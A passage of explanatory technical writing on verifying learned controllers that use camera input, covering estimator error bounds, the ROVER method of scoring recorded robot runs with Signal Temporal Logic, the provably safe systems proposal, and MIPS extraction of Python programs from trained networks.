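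A surrogate program that takes the image as input has the same problem. Without an equation that links states to images, the verifier cannot compute the program's action in a given state, so it cannot check a barrier certificate or compute a reachable set. Bastani and colleagues avoided the problem in Atari Pong by giving their decision tree the positions and speeds of the objects instead of the pixels. A real robot would need another component to estimate those quantities from the image.

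If the estimate's error has a proved bound, the safety proof can allow for that error. For example, the first Duffing rule sets the action to 0.39x − 1.41y, so if the estimates of x and y are each off by at most e, the action is off by at most 1.8e. The earlier calculation left room for an error of about 0.5 in the action after allowing for the control delay, so the program could tolerate an error of about 0.28 in each estimate. It is hard to prove that the estimator's errors stay within 0.28 for every image the camera might produce. An engineer could train a second network to generate images from states and verify the loop with that network in place of the camera, but the proof would cover only the generated images.

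Without such a model, engineers can still test the whole system. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) treat a robot's perception, planning and control software as a single opaque component and judge it only by recorded runs. They write requirements in *Signal Temporal Logic*, a formal language for describing how measured values should behave over time. They then score each run by how far it met or broke a requirement. If the speed limit is 10 and the robot's highest speed is 12, the score is −2.

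Sakano and colleagues applied this method to a racing game, with 100 recorded runs, and to a mobile robot. Retraining the controllers in response to the scores raised the rate at which runs met six requirements by an average of 43.8%, but the worst violation became less severe for only three of the six. A reviewer who looked only at average scores could therefore miss a failure that had not improved. Sakano and colleagues say they do not address how to find rare events. Their method gives regulators a precise way to describe and compare observed behaviour, but it does not prove that an unobserved run will be safe.

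### Extracting programs for tasks beyond control

Some researchers hope to use programs and proofs to make much more general AI systems safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building AI systems that provably meet requirements set by humans. They argue that this is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence. They expect such proofs to become more and more routine with progress in automated theorem proving and *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks carry out their computations.

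*Opening the AI black box* (2024) takes a "modest first step" towards automating program extraction. Its method, MIPS, examines a trained network's internal states and converts the learned algorithm into Python code. MIPS recovered a working program for 32 of the 62 simple algorithmic tasks in a benchmark. A program that can do the whole task can replace the network.

These tasks are far simpler than those of a general AI system, and many of them have an exact definition of a correct answer. To verify a physical controller, an engineer needs an equation for the plant and a definition of the unsafe states. Verifying a general system would also require a model of the people, computers and institutions that its actions affect. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely enough to define which actions are permitted. That is a much stronger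 assumption than any in the control examples, where even a two-variable oscillator requires careful checks of step size, timing and rounding.
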